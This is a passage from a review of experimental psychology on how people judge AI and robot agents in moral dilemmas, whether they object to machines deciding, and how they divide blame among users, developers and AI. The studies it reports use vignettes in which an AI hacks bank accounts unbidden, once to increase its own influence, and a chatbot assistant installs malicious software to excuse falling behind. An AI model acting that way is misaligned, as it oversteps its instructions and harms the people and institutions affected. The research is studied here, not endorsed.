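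Chu and Liu did find a difference, with more participants thinking that a robot should act than that a human should. Researchers call it a value fork when people think an AI ought to act differently from a human in the same situation. Other participants judged decisions that the agents had already made. In both dilemmas, and for both agents, they rated a decision as more moral if it was the one people had thought the agent should make.

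Zhang and colleagues' footbridge results don't fit this. Their 194 students rated pushing someone as more wrong than doing nothing (65 against 39 out of 100) and less permissible (38 against 63). Whether the agent was a human or an AI made no reliable difference to any rating. The students rated the AI's push as less permissible than the human's (34 against 41), but that difference could easily be chance.

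Zhang and colleagues suggest that pushing someone provokes such a strong emotional reaction that people pay little attention to who did it, whereas at the switch they are calmer and have time to ask whether an AI should be making the decision. The researchers call this speculation because they didn't measure emotions. It also doesn't explain why Chu and Liu's participants did distinguish between humans and robots on the footbridge. A simpler explanation may be that the two studies described different kinds of AI. Chu and Liu described a robot, which could plausibly push somebody, while Zhang and colleagues described an "artificial intelligence program", and it is hard to picture how a program would do that.

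### The fisherman and the drunk motorboaters

The switch and footbridge dilemmas share a weakness, because in both the agent must act to save the greater number but can obey the rule against killing by doing nothing. If people blame a robot for not pulling the switch, they may be objecting to its inaction rather than to its failure to save the most lives. It is easy to understand why a human repairman would freeze, but people may question the purpose of a repair robot that does nothing.

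Sundvall and colleagues wrote a story in which the agent has to act. Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat. All three end up in the water, and the motorboaters drift away from the fisherman. The agent, either a human lifeguard or a rescue robot, sees the accident but has time to rescue only the motorboaters or the fisherman. Rescuing the motorboaters would save more lives, but they caused the crash and the fisherman did nothing wrong.

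The researchers ran eight studies, including experiments with 3,752 participants in total and a web survey of about 19,000 people. In the first experiment, 216 Finnish speakers rated their approval of the rescue on a seven-point scale. When the lifeguard was a robot, they rated saving the fisherman about one point higher than saving the motorboaters. When the lifeguard was human, the difference was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance. So people approved of the robot less when it saved more lives, the opposite of what we would expect if they wanted machines to be utilitarian.

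Two laboratory experiments in Helsinki gave broadly similar results, although the robot's described appearance and intelligence made some difference. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023) also found an effect of appearance. Sundvall and colleagues then tested whether people favoured the fisherman because they assumed motorboat owners were rich. This version had only one motorboater, described as having either high or low social status. Status had a small effect, but participants strongly preferred saving the fisherman either way. They made no reliable distinction between human and robot lifeguards, perhaps because there was no longer an extra life to weigh against the fisherman's innocence.

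The web survey, run with the Finnish public broadcaster Yleisradio, asked only about a robot. People rated how acceptable each rescue would be on a seven-point scale:

| Cause of the crash | Robot saves the fisherman | Robot saves the two motorboaters |
|---|---|---|
| Motorboaters were drunk | 6.32 | 2.94 |
| Motor malfunctioned | 4.93 | 5.10 |

When nobody was at fault, people preferred saving two people to saving one by only 0.17 points. When the two were drunk, people preferred saving the one, a fisherman, by more than three points. Everyone saw the drunk version first, which may have weakened their preference for saving the two when nobody was at fault. Even so, the survey gives little support to the idea that people mainly want a robot to save as many lives as possible.

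The survey couldn't show whether people would want the same from a human, so two larger experiments compared a human lifeguard with an android one and varied who was drunk. One had 912 English-speaking participants and the other 811 in the Czech Republic. In both, people much preferred that the lifeguard save the innocent, whether the lifeguard was a human or an android.

The clearest difference in how people judged the android and human lifeguards appeared when the lifeguard saved a drunk fisherman and let two innocent motorboaters drown, a choice that neither the number of lives nor innocence could justify. People found this less acceptable from the android than from the human, by 0.69 points in the first experiment and 0.76 in the second. When the lifeguard saved two drunk motorboaters instead of an innocent fisherman, the English-speaking participants judged the android and the human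 alike, while the Czech participants judged the android more harshly by 0.40 points.

These results make it less certain that people condemn a robot more than a human for saving two guilty people. The strong preference for saving the innocent held up better, as did the especially harsh judgment of a robot whose choice has nothing in its favor. In a final experiment with 915 participants, either everyone in the water was to blame for the crash or nobody was, and people then preferred saving the two motorboaters.

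People therefore want a robot to save more lives when the victims don't otherwise differ in important ways. But if they simply wanted machines to be utilitarian, they would also have preferred saving two drunk people to saving one sober person, and they clearly didn't. A utilitarian could argue that rescuing the innocent first would save more lives in the long run by discouraging drunk boating, but few people are likely to decide how much to drink based on a lifeguard's priorities. It is also unclear how far the preference for innocence goes, since no story involved a choice between one innocent person and ten or twenty guilty ones.

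Fairness, like innocence, can weigh against the number of people helped. According to Chen and Xie, Kneer and Viehoff found that when an agent has to distribute scarce resources, people more often want an AI than a human to choose fairness over the greatest total welfare. This difference between what people want from AIs and from humans is the opposite of the one that Malle and colleagues reported in 2015.

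People's support for sacrifice by self-driving cars can depend on whether they would be the passengers. Sundvall and colleagues cite research in which people around the world wanted the cars to save as many lives as possible, even at the passengers' expense. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which people approved of such cars and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers at all costs. People can also approve of cars that save the most lives without wanting more sacrifice from a car than from a human driver.

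### When the story mentions the engineers

In most of these stories, the robot seems to decide for itself, though the people who built it may have settled its choice in advance. Chen and Xie tested whether reminding people of this changes what they want the robot to do.

They recruited 1,002 participants online in August 2025, with quotas to approximate the US population by sex, age and ethnicity. Each participant read one of four versions of the mine-train story. One version had a repairman and another had a robot. In the other two, the company's engineers had programmed the robot, and participants judged either whether the robot should divert the train or whether the engineers should program it to do so.

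| Whose decision people judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Mentioning the engineers made people less willing to approve of the sacrifice. The permissibility figure was about nine points lower for the programmed robot than for the repairman (p = .027) and the robot whose programmers weren't mentioned (p = .029). The figure for the engineers was about eight points lower than for the same two agents, right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .050 and .053).

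Support for the view that the agent should sacrifice one person was 10.4 points lower for the programmed robot than for the robot whose story didn't mention engineers (p = .008), and 13.4 points lower for the engineers (p = .001). Compared with the repairman, support was only 4.8 points lower for the programmed robot (p = .233) and 7.8 points lower for the engineers (p = .058), and neither difference was statistically significant. This is good evidence that people are less supportive of a robot sacrificing someone when they are reminded of its makers, but weaker evidence that they hold engineers to a stricter standard than a repairman.

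Even with the engineers in view, most people still favoured diverting the train. Of all 1,002 participants, 89 said the agent should divert the train even though doing so was impermissible. Chen and Xie suggest that in a tragic dilemma, a duty to save lives can override the rule against killing without cancelling it. Some of the 89 may instead have been uncomfortable calling any killing permissible. Another 43 said that diverting the train was permissible but that the agent should not do it. This is less puzzling, since people often think someone has a right to do something they would advise against.

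Participants also explained their answers in a sentence or two. A language model sorted the explanations into themes, so this part of the study is more tentative. The most common theme in every version was the number of lives, which one participant called "basic math". The model classified 72.7% of explanations for the robot as utilitarian and 17.3% as deontological, compared with 60.6% and 26.7% for the engineers.

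People's explanations give some clues about why mentioning engineers matters. The distinction between killing and letting die came up in 14.2% of explanations about the repairman and 12.0% of those about the engineers, but in only 7.2% for each version in which people judged the robot. People seem to think more about killing when a human makes the choice. The objection that robots shouldn't make life-or-death decisions appeared in 7.6% of explanations about the robot and 12.4% of those about the programmed robot, but only 5.6% of those about the engineers.

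Chen and Xie offer two possible reasons for the drop in approval. One is that engineers who program a robot to sacrifice one person for four turn a tragic exception into a rule that may apply in every mine that buys the robot, while the repairman makes a single decision. The engineers also have time to think, which the repairman doesn't. The other possible reason is that people object to letting a machine make such a decision at all.

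The second reason fits the answers about the programmed robot fairly well, because objections to robots making these decisions were more common there. It fits the answers about the engineers less well. Those objections were rarer than for the robot alone, yet approval was about as low as for the programmed robot. The worry about a standing rule may explain more in the engineers' case. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the engineers were operating the robot remotely during this one emergency. If approval then rose to the repairman's level, the rule was probably what troubled people.

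Knowing more about AI did not appear to change people's answers or the effect of mentioning the engineers. People's broader moral concerns mattered more. Participants who thought it important for behaviour to be proportional to its consequences were more likely to approve of diverting the train, and those who cared more about purity were less likely to.

Participants also rated purity as more important for judging AI than for judging humans, by 1.3 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale. But for humans they were asked whether behaviour violates "sacred standards", while for AI they were given the statement that people must not use AI systems in ways that violate human dignity. Many people with no interest in the sacred would agree with the statement about AI, so the gap may have little to do with how participants see AI.

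Finally, Chen and Xie's story describes the robot only as "programmed" by engineers, so readers could picture someone writing an explicit instruction to kill one miner whenever that would save four. But many current AI systems learn much of their behaviour from data, and their designers may not know what the systems would do at the switch. People might be less critical of engineers who never chose the sacrifice, or more critical of them for putting a robot in the mine without knowing what it would do.

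## Do people object to the decision, or to an AI making it?

People may object to an AI making a decision even when they agree with the decision itself. In the same way, a hospital porter who orders an operation on an unconscious patient has done something wrong, even if the operation was the right choice and a surgeon would have ordered it, because the porter had no authority to decide. Someone who would divert the mine train can still hold that a robot shouldn't decide who dies, and some of Chen and Xie's participants made that objection.

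A participant who objects only to an AI making the decision may have no separate question in which to say so. The objection could then lead them to rate the act more harshly, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the participant thinks the AI chose badly.

People who object to an AI making a decision may have reasons other than prejudice. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that when someone's fundamental interests are at stake, especially life and liberty, a decision by a non-human can be an injustice even if human experts agree that it is the right one. On this view, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent who takes responsibility for the decision, so making the AI more accurate or less biased wouldn't solve the problem.

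### Machines in charge

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies with online participants from the United States and Canada. In most of them, each participant read about either a human or a machine with the power to make a grave decision. Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, whether it was appropriate for this agent to make such decisions, whether it should be the one to make them, and whether someone should forbid it from making them. Bigman and Gray averaged the answers into a permissibility score. Unlike most of the questions in earlier experiments, these are about who makes the decision, not what the decision is.

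In the surgery story, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably never walk again. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving, no outcome given | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole, no outcome given | 3.42 | 1.80 |
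| Surgery, and Jason dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Surgery, and Jason recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

The successful operation is the most informative case because Dr Jones and HealthComp make the same choice and Jason recovers either way. People were still less willing to let HealthComp decide. They even rated HealthComp slightly lower after a success than Dr Jones after a death, but those two ratings come from separate studies, and the story in which Jason dies also includes praise for the doctor's compassion.

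Another study varied the outcome of the missile strike. When the strike killed the terrorist and only slightly injured a few bystanders, people gave higher ratings to both the colonel and the computer, and the gap between them didn't reliably change (p = .112). Permissibility averaged 3.08 after a success and 2.37 after a failure. So the outcome affects people's answers even when the question is about who should decide. Similarly, people's objection to an AI having the role could affect how they rate its act.

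Both objections can appear in one experiment. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (2025), participants judged a car that could save either one person or two, and they knew the result. They found it less permissible for an AI than for a human driver to make the decision. They also gave lower ratings for saving one person instead of two, but when that one person was the car's driver, they did so only if a human had made the decision.

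Bigman and Gray explain this objection by arguing that people think moral decisions require a full mind, one that can both think and feel. On five-point scales, participants rated the parole computer 2.73 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, and the parole committee 3.88 and 3.70. In both surgery studies, the gap between how permissible participants found human and machine decisions was no longer reliable once the researchers accounted for ratings of thinking and feeling. In the parole study, part of the gap remained.

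That evidence is correlational, and an attempt to make HealthComp seem more capable of feeling had little effect on permissibility ratings. Some participants heard it describe its emotions in an expressive voice, while others heard a flat voice say that it had none. The ratings for feeling rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility only rose from 2.29 to 2.43, which could be chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with emotions unsettles people, which would cancel out any benefit. People also may not have believed the voice, since 1.95 out of 5 is still very low.

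### Advice, expertise and passing on the decision

People are much more comfortable with a machine that advises a human than with one that makes the decision itself. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's surgery, 64 chose Dr Jones with advice from HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones alone and only 4 chose HealthComp. Most people therefore see some value in the machine's calculations but want a human to make the final decision.

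Expertise can also make people more willing to let an AI decide, if they can see that it performs better than the human. In one study, participants chose directly between a doctor and an AI system. Only 7% chose the AI when both had a success rate of 75%, but 72% chose it when its rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%.

This is one of the few results that show how much reliability people would give up to keep a human in charge. Nearly everyone preferred the human when the human was no more likely to fail than the AI, but most no longer did when the human would fail five times as often. The 28% who still preferred the human either cared a great deal about having a human decide or didn't believe the figures.

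The advantage disappeared when each participant read about only one decision-maker. Although everyone was told that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, participants found an expert HealthComp no more acceptable than an average one. They rated the average doctor slightly above the expert HealthComp (2.94 against 2.63), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Most research on AI agents uses between-subjects designs like this one, so mentioning in a vignette that an AI is highly accurate may do little to change how people judge it.

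Bigman and Gray's participants judged decisions that somebody else would make. People who face a moral decision of their own may feel differently. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave 5,639 participants in two experiments a real moral decision that they could hand over. People handed it over significantly more often when the alternative decision-maker was an AI than when it was another person. Perhaps it feels worse to burden another person with a hard choice than to leave it to a machine. People who object to machines making moral decisions in general may still use one to avoid making a moral decision themselves.

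### Applying rules already written

Bigman and Gray deliberately chose extreme cases, so their results don't show whether people object as strongly when a machine makes a less serious moral decision. They also didn't test whether people dislike machines making decisions that don't involve morality.

Whether people object can also depend on the AI's job. An AI that decides whether a factory's working conditions are acceptable is making a moral decision. If the company has already adopted rules against forced labour, an AI that checks whether suppliers follow them has a more modest job. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, call this second job moral compliance and tested it in five studies.

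In the first four studies, a company put either an AI or a human executive in charge of compliance, and participants mainly rated how willing they would be to buy from it. They slightly preferred the company with the AI. For athletic shoes, for example, willingness to buy averaged 4.88 out of 7 with the AI and 4.53 with the executive. The gap was larger for a bank, where the averages were 5.24 and 4.21, but that measure also included whether participants thought the agent's role was appropriate.

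Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation is that people don't suspect an AI of ulterior motives. In the bank study, participants rated such motives at 3.02 out of 7 for the AI and 4.36 for the human. But the stories also said that the company paid its executives according to its profits, which gave the human a reason to ignore violations. The results may therefore show only that people prefer an AI to a person with a conflict of interest.

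The fourth study tested whether the AI's advantage came from its apparent lack of ulterior motives. Some of the 601 participants were told that the AI or the executive had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines, which should have removed the advantage if this explanation was right. Willingness to buy fell sharply for both, but the AI's advantage stayed almost the same, at 0.30 points with the information and 0.32 without it. Participants still suspected the human more than the AI, so the explanation could be right, but the experiment didn't confirm it.

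In the fifth study, which dropped the executive, 302 Americans judged whether an AI called Evalu8 or a human called Everett would produce more ethical outcomes at a clothing company. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant a complete preference for the AI, answers averaged 46.89 when the job was to apply existing rules and 34.47 when it was to decide what the rules should be.

Both averages lean towards the human. The second clearly favours Everett, but the first is so close to the midpoint that the difference could easily be chance. So people's preference for a human largely disappears when the AI only has to apply rules, but they don't start to prefer the AI. The answers were also spread widely across the scale, so the averages don't show how strongly people disagreed.

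Participants' reasons also changed with whether the job was to set the rules or to apply them. For setting the rules, 52% said that moral decisions need a human because they involve emotion or complexity, compared with 33% for applying them. The share who mentioned the AI's lack of selfish motives was 18% for setting the rules and 35% for applying them.

### When people don't know who wrote the answer

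Researchers can also separate the decision from the decision-maker by hiding who made the decision. In a Turing test, a computer passes if judges can't tell its answers from a human's. A moral Turing test uses answers to moral questions, and in some versions the judges also say which answers are better.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 Americans ten pairs of short passages. Each pair explained why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. One passage was by the language model GPT-4 and the other by a student on an introductory philosophy course. The researchers picked the best answers from 68 students but used GPT-4's first attempts.

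Participants first compared the passages without being told that an AI had written some of them, and only seven guessed it. They rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the student passages. They also agreed with GPT-4's passage more often than with the student's, by about two pairs in every ten. Ratings of compassion did not differ reliably.

Aharoni and colleagues then told participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair, and 80% of them identified the right one more than half the time. Although the participants had preferred the AI's moral reasoning when they didn't know its source, they averaged only 2.38 out of 5 when asked how willing they would be to seek moral advice from an AI. They did not rate the passages again after learning about the AI, so the study can't show whether knowing would have lowered the ratings.

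In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), a study co-written by a Google DeepMind researcher, people and two older language models from the GPT-3.5 family answered 60 dilemmas and everyday questions and gave their reasons. Another 230 people each read about 45 of the answers. For each answer, they guessed whether a human or an AI had written it, with a small bonus for being right, and said whether they agreed with the answer and the reasons.

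People agreed with the AI's answers more than the humans' in the most personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge, and less on questions with no moral content. But in all three types of question, they agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, whether or not an AI had written them.

Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI. But participants guessed the source themselves, so disliking an answer may have led them to think an AI wrote it, rather than the reverse. Words such as "save" and "lives" predicted disagreement, and in one set of answers they also made people more likely to suspect an AI. The bias was not reliable in personal dilemmas for the newer of the two models. Researchers have to assign the "human" or "AI" label at random to find out whether the label itself changes people's reactions.

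### Advice with a label

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, did assign the label at random. In the first of their four studies, 1,008 people in the UK read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding a group of people in hiding. An adviser labelled as human or AI then recommended either sacrificing one person for the greater good or refusing to kill. Both kinds of adviser gave identical reasons.

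Participants trusted an AI less than a human who gave the same advice, and were less willing to trust it on other issues. They also said they would blame someone more for following the AI's advice. The difference in trust remained after accounting for whether participants agreed with the advice.

People also judged advisers by their advice, and were wary of both humans and AIs that recommended killing someone as a means of saving others. When the analysis accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice, they trusted utilitarian advisers less even in dilemmas where the death was only a side effect. Participants in Myers and Everett's research expected AIs to give utilitarian advice, which could put an AI adviser at a disadvantage before it gives any. That expectation may be wrong, since the models in Garcia and colleagues' study were no more utilitarian than the human participants,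 and one was less so in personal dilemmas.

Participants who agreed with a human adviser on one problem tended to expect to agree with that adviser on another, but agreeing with an AI did not have the same effect (p = .031). Participants seem to have treated the AI's good advice as something of a fluke.

People may distrust an AI on moral questions and still be influenced by its advice, perhaps because they find its reasons convincing. In four studies for a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found that advice from an AI changed people's moral decisions about as much as advice from a human.

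### How much of a harsh rating is about the role?

In Myers and Everett's first study, people's trust in an adviser depended somewhat on whether it was a human or an AI, but much more on whether they agreed with its advice. The study's statistics roughly imply that, leaving aside variation explained by other factors, agreement accounted for about 24% of the variation in trust when the death was a means to an end and 17% when it was a side effect. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI accounted for about 1% and 5%, respectively.

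The objection is probably stronger when an AI makes the decision than when it only advises, because an adviser leaves the final choice to a human. Bigman and Gray found large gaps, of 0.7 to 1.6 points on a five-point scale, but they asked people directly about the role. It is less clear how large the gaps would be if people rated the act instead.

If people's objection to an AI making moral decisions carried over fully to their judgments of what it does, they would judge an AI more harshly than a human whatever it chose. Blame followed this pattern in Zhang and colleagues' first trolley experiment, but ratings of wrongness did not. The overall difference in blame didn't reappear in their third experiment.

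The tsunami results are also mixed. People rated the algorithm below the politician even when the gamble saved everyone, which fits an objection to an algorithm making the decision. But they rated the two similarly on morality when both chose the safe option, although the algorithm was still deciding the fate of 10,000 people. An objection to algorithms making such decisions can't by itself explain why the gap depended on the choice. It explains even less about biased hiring, where people are usually angrier at a human than at an algorithm.

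The objection to an AI making the decision may therefore explain much of the extra blame when an AI openly makes a life-or-death choice that people would otherwise accept. It probably explains little of the harshness in stories about accidents, where the AI isn't taking a grave decision away from anyone. Even in the mine-train story, few participants gave this objection as a reason, although some may have had it in mind without writing it down.

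It is also unclear whether the objection is specific to machines. Bigman and Gray compared their machines with a doctor, a colonel and a parole committee, each with recognised authority to make the decision. If people objected just as strongly to a porter who ordered Jason's operation, they might object to HealthComp because it lacks authority rather than because it lacks a human mind.

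## Who is blamed and punished when an AI agent does harm?

An AI agent usually follows somebody's instructions and runs on software that somebody else built. If it does harm, people can blame the user, the developer or the company that deployed it, as well as the AI itself. Many vignettes mention only one or two of these parties, so participants' ratings can't show how they would divide the blame among all of them.

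### A request to make money

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, wrote a series of stories about a hacked bank. Henry Brown uses a powerful AI system that is popular around the world. The AI breaks into hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. In one of the five studies, about 160 people from the UK and the US each read one of three versions:

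- Henry tells the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank, and it does so.
- Henry tells the AI only to "generate money quickly". The AI considers various options and decides to hack the bank.
- Henry merely tells the AI that he has political plans and wants to raise funds for a campaign. The AI decides that money would increase its own influence on society and hacks the bank to get it.

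Participants rated how much blame the AI and Henry each deserved, out of 100.

| Who made the choices | Blame for the AI | Blame for Henry |
|---|---|---|
| Henry chose the goal and the means | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Henry chose the goal, the AI chose the means | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chose the goal and the means | 73.2 | 49.4 |

In a story about a bank hack involving a man named Henry and an AI, people gave more blame to whichever of them had decided on the hack. When Henry ordered it, the AI carried out every step and still got much less blame than he did. In earlier research on similar cases with two humans, people usually saw the one who carried out the act as more of a cause than the one who ordered it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that the difference arises because an AI seems less free than a human to ignore its instructions. The wording may also have added to Henry's blame, since the story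 calls him "malicious" only in the version where he orders the hack, although most readers would probably have concluded that themselves.

The oddest result in the table is Henry's average blame rating of 49.4 in the last version, where he only talked about his plans. People blamed him as much as when he had asked the AI for money. Some participants may think that anyone who uses a powerful AI accepts some responsibility for what it does. The ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 points, so many people probably blamed Henry very little while others blamed him heavily.

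A smaller study with 50 people used the version in which Henry asks only for money and got similar results, with ratings of 78.4 for the AI and 45 for Henry. About 26% of participants' explanations for their ratings referred to what the AI or Henry intended or could foresee, 20% to autonomy and 18% to breaking a norm.

### When the AI gives the orders

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. The AI now wants money for a political campaign of its own, and Henry does the hacking. Another 160 people read that the AI had either told Henry to hack the bank or told him only to make money, in which case the hack was his idea. With both sets of stories, it is possible to compare a human and an AI in the same role:

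| Role | Blame for a human | Blame for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 86.7 | 57.3 |
| Carries out a hack on the other's orders | 87.1 | 47.4 |
| Asks the other only to make money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Decides to hack after a request for money | 93.9 | 73.7 |

In every role, the human got 20 to 40 points more blame than the AI. The two columns come partly from separate studies, whose participants averaged about 38 and 45 years old, but this age difference is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The result matches the fertiliser experiment, in which people blamed a robot less than an employee for the same decision. It also resembles the result for shared-car crashes in which both drivers made a mistake, where the story also included both a human and a machine.

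Carro and Lagnado use psychologist Mark Alicke's theory that blame depends on personal control to explain the pattern. According to the theory, people consider whether someone acted freely and on purpose, how much the act contributed to the harm, and whether the person wanted and expected the result. An AI that follows Henry's order may seem to have had no choice. But Henry could easily have refused the AI's order, so if he obeys, people may conclude that he wanted the bank's money too.

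This is plausible, but the researchers did not ask participants how much control they thought Henry and the AI had. A study could test this by telling some participants that the AI had refused similar requests from other users. Its obedience to Henry would then look more like a choice, and participants should blame it more, closer to how much they blame Henry.

### The developer and the parts of the machine

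Neither set of stories mentions who built the AI. Carro and Lagnado added a developer in their fourth study, which had 159 participants. In the version where Henry orders the hack, the developer found in testing that the AI can suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the version where Henry asks only for money, the developer didn't test the AI properly, and Henry goes grocery shopping while it works unsupervised.

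| What Henry asked for | Blame for Henry | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hack | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| Only money | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

Participants blamed the developer more than the AI in both versions, and more than anyone else when Henry had asked only for money. They blamed a developer who ignored a warning about as much as one who never did the proper tests (p = .290). This is surprising, because ignoring a known danger would normally seem worse than not knowing about it. Participants also rated the warned developer as better able to foresee the harm (81 out of 100, against 62). However, in that version Henry wanted to rob a bank, which may have shifted some of the blame from the developer to him.

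Adding the developer did not reliably change how much people blamed the AI. But when Henry had asked only for money, blame for him fell from 49.7 to 36.4 (p = .044), even though in the new story he was also at fault for leaving the AI unattended. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human to the story affects only how people judge the humans already in it.

Their fifth study makes that conclusion doubtful. It left out the developer and described the AI as a language model that interprets Henry's request and plans the steps, plus an "agentic tool" that carries them out. When Henry had asked only for money, people gave 79.3 points of blame to the tool and 69.9 to the language model, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = .039). Henry's blame fell to 28.2, lower than when the developer was included, even though there was no other human to blame.

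Perhaps any additional party makes the user's contribution look smaller. Explaining how the AI planned and carried out the hack may also have made it clearer to readers that Henry had nothing to do with it. Some people may have held Henry's political campaign against him, and neither the developer story nor the two-component story mentions it. But the first, smaller study didn't mention it either, and he still got 45 points there.

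None of this reduced Henry's blame when he had ordered the hack himself. In that case, with the AI split into two parts, his blame was 92.9, compared with 49.7 for the tool and 48.1 for the language model.

Carro and Lagnado's participants also estimated how likely the hack would have been without each party's contribution. This matters in court because a claimant usually has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. When Henry ordered the hack, participants rated the chance that it would have happened without him at about 23 out of 100 if the story had no developer, and 59 if it included the careless developer. Perhaps they thought somebody else would have misused such a dangerous system if Henry hadn't. But they blamed him just as much in both versions, so their blame seems to have had little to do with whether he made a difference.

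### Can an AI take the blame for a company?

In 2020, the Stanford Medical Center drew up a priority list for Covid vaccines. Only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident doctors received doses, although many residents were treating Covid patients. The list included some administrators and people working from home. The hospital's leaders apologised and blamed the mistake on a "very complex" algorithm, and some of the protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks".

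In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo uses this case to introduce the worry that companies could use their AIs as scapegoats. The idea is that people who see more of a mind in an AI will blame it more and, as a result, blame the people behind it less.

In the first study, 180 participants each read three stories based on real incidents. In one, Mia, a photo service's AI, labels a man's African American friends as gorillas. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. They also rated how much of a mind the AI had, based on abilities such as planning, making intentional decisions and feeling emotions. For each extra point on this seven-point scale, participants gave the AI about four percentage points more of the responsibility and the company about three percentage points less. The programmer's and the government's shares did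 not reliably fall.

Shank and DeSanti found in 2018 that people who saw more mind in an AI blamed it more for real incidents. Joo points out that this result was also a correlation, so it couldn't show that seeing a mind caused the blame. People who had already decided to blame the AI might have seen more mind in it to justify blaming it.

Joo's second study addressed this by varying how human the AI seemed. Some of the 163 participants read about Tay, a program for distributing vaccines or censoring news, described as a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and has a dog. Others read about the same program without a name or hobbies. The human description raised ratings of the AI's mind only from 2.31 to 3.03 out of 7, but it also raised blame for the AI by about two-thirds of a point (p = .02). Blame for the programmers, company and government did not fall and, if anything, rose slightly.

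The results differ because participants gave their answers in different ways. In the second study, they rated each party separately, so they could blame the AI more without blaming anyone less. In the first study, they divided a fixed total of blame, so every point they added for the AI had to come from another party. Dividing a fixed total shows whose share falls most when the AI's share rises, but it can't show that people have become more forgiving of the company.

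The third study again asked participants to divide 100% of the blame. In the scenario, an AI shows a violent cartoon to a three-year-old, and in some versions the AI is called Tony and plays the guitar. The 101 participants gave the AI a larger share and the company a smaller one when the AI was Tony than when it had no name. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and got p-values of .04 and .045. The more common two-tailed tests would have roughly doubled both, to above .05.

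There is fairly good evidence that people blame an AI more if it seems to have a mind, but only weak evidence that they then blame the company less. Joo found that people blamed the company more than the AI, however human the AI seemed.

Other studies suggest that using an AI can make a company look worse. People held a company more responsible for offensive advertisements and sketches (Hidalgo and colleagues) and for crashes (Stojilović and colleagues) if it had used an AI instead of a human. A marketer or comedian can take some of the responsibility for bad taste, but if the company used an AI, it is the only obvious human party.

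However, Hidalgo and colleagues compared a human employee with an AI, while Joo compared a plain AI with a more humanlike one. A company could therefore get more blame for using an AI instead of a person, but giving the AI a name and a personality could reduce that extra blame a little. An experiment with a human employee, a plain AI and a humanlike AI could test this if participants rated each party separately.

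People with something to lose may also judge differently from people reading a story. Joo cites research by Dong and Bocian in which people held an AI responsible for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. Carro and Lagnado's participants had no reason to protect Henry, but a real user in his position might put nearly all the blame on the AI.

### When one AI damages the reputation of others

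People may also think worse of AIs that had nothing to do with the harm. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) studied this with a story about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. The assistant deliberately installs malicious software on the company's equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. This disrupts its coworkers' work and gets many of them into trouble. In a neutral version, the assistant installs ordinary software and everyone carries on as usual.

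In the first experiment, 727 participants rated how likely the assistant was to do various immoral things, and then rated chatbot assistants or human personal assistants as a group. In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant was called Ezal, a name that could belong to a human or a machine, and the groups were "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The table shows how immoral participants expected each group to be, on a scale from 1 to 7.

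| Group | After neutral behaviour | After wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

One bad assistant damaged the reputation of both chatbot assistants and human assistants, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant (p = .07). In the second experiment, an agent called Ezal was presented as either an AI or a human. Ezal's wrongdoing lowered people's opinion of AIs in general but not of humans in general. It also made people less inclined to think that AIs deserve moral concern, from an average of 4.28 to 3.65. Yet after the wrongdoing, people rated the AI Ezal as slightly less immoral than the human Ezal (5.17 against 5.58).

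Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. They suggest that people know from experience how much humans vary but see AIs as much alike, as people often see members of groups they don't belong to.

The comparison between AIs and humans is uneven, though. People have met thousands of humans, so one more dishonest person should hardly change what they think of humanity. They know far less about AIs, so a single example can reasonably count for more. An office assistant is also a fairly typical AI, but it would be strange to treat one office worker as typical of all humans. In the first experiment, where the groups matched better, there was no reliable double standard.

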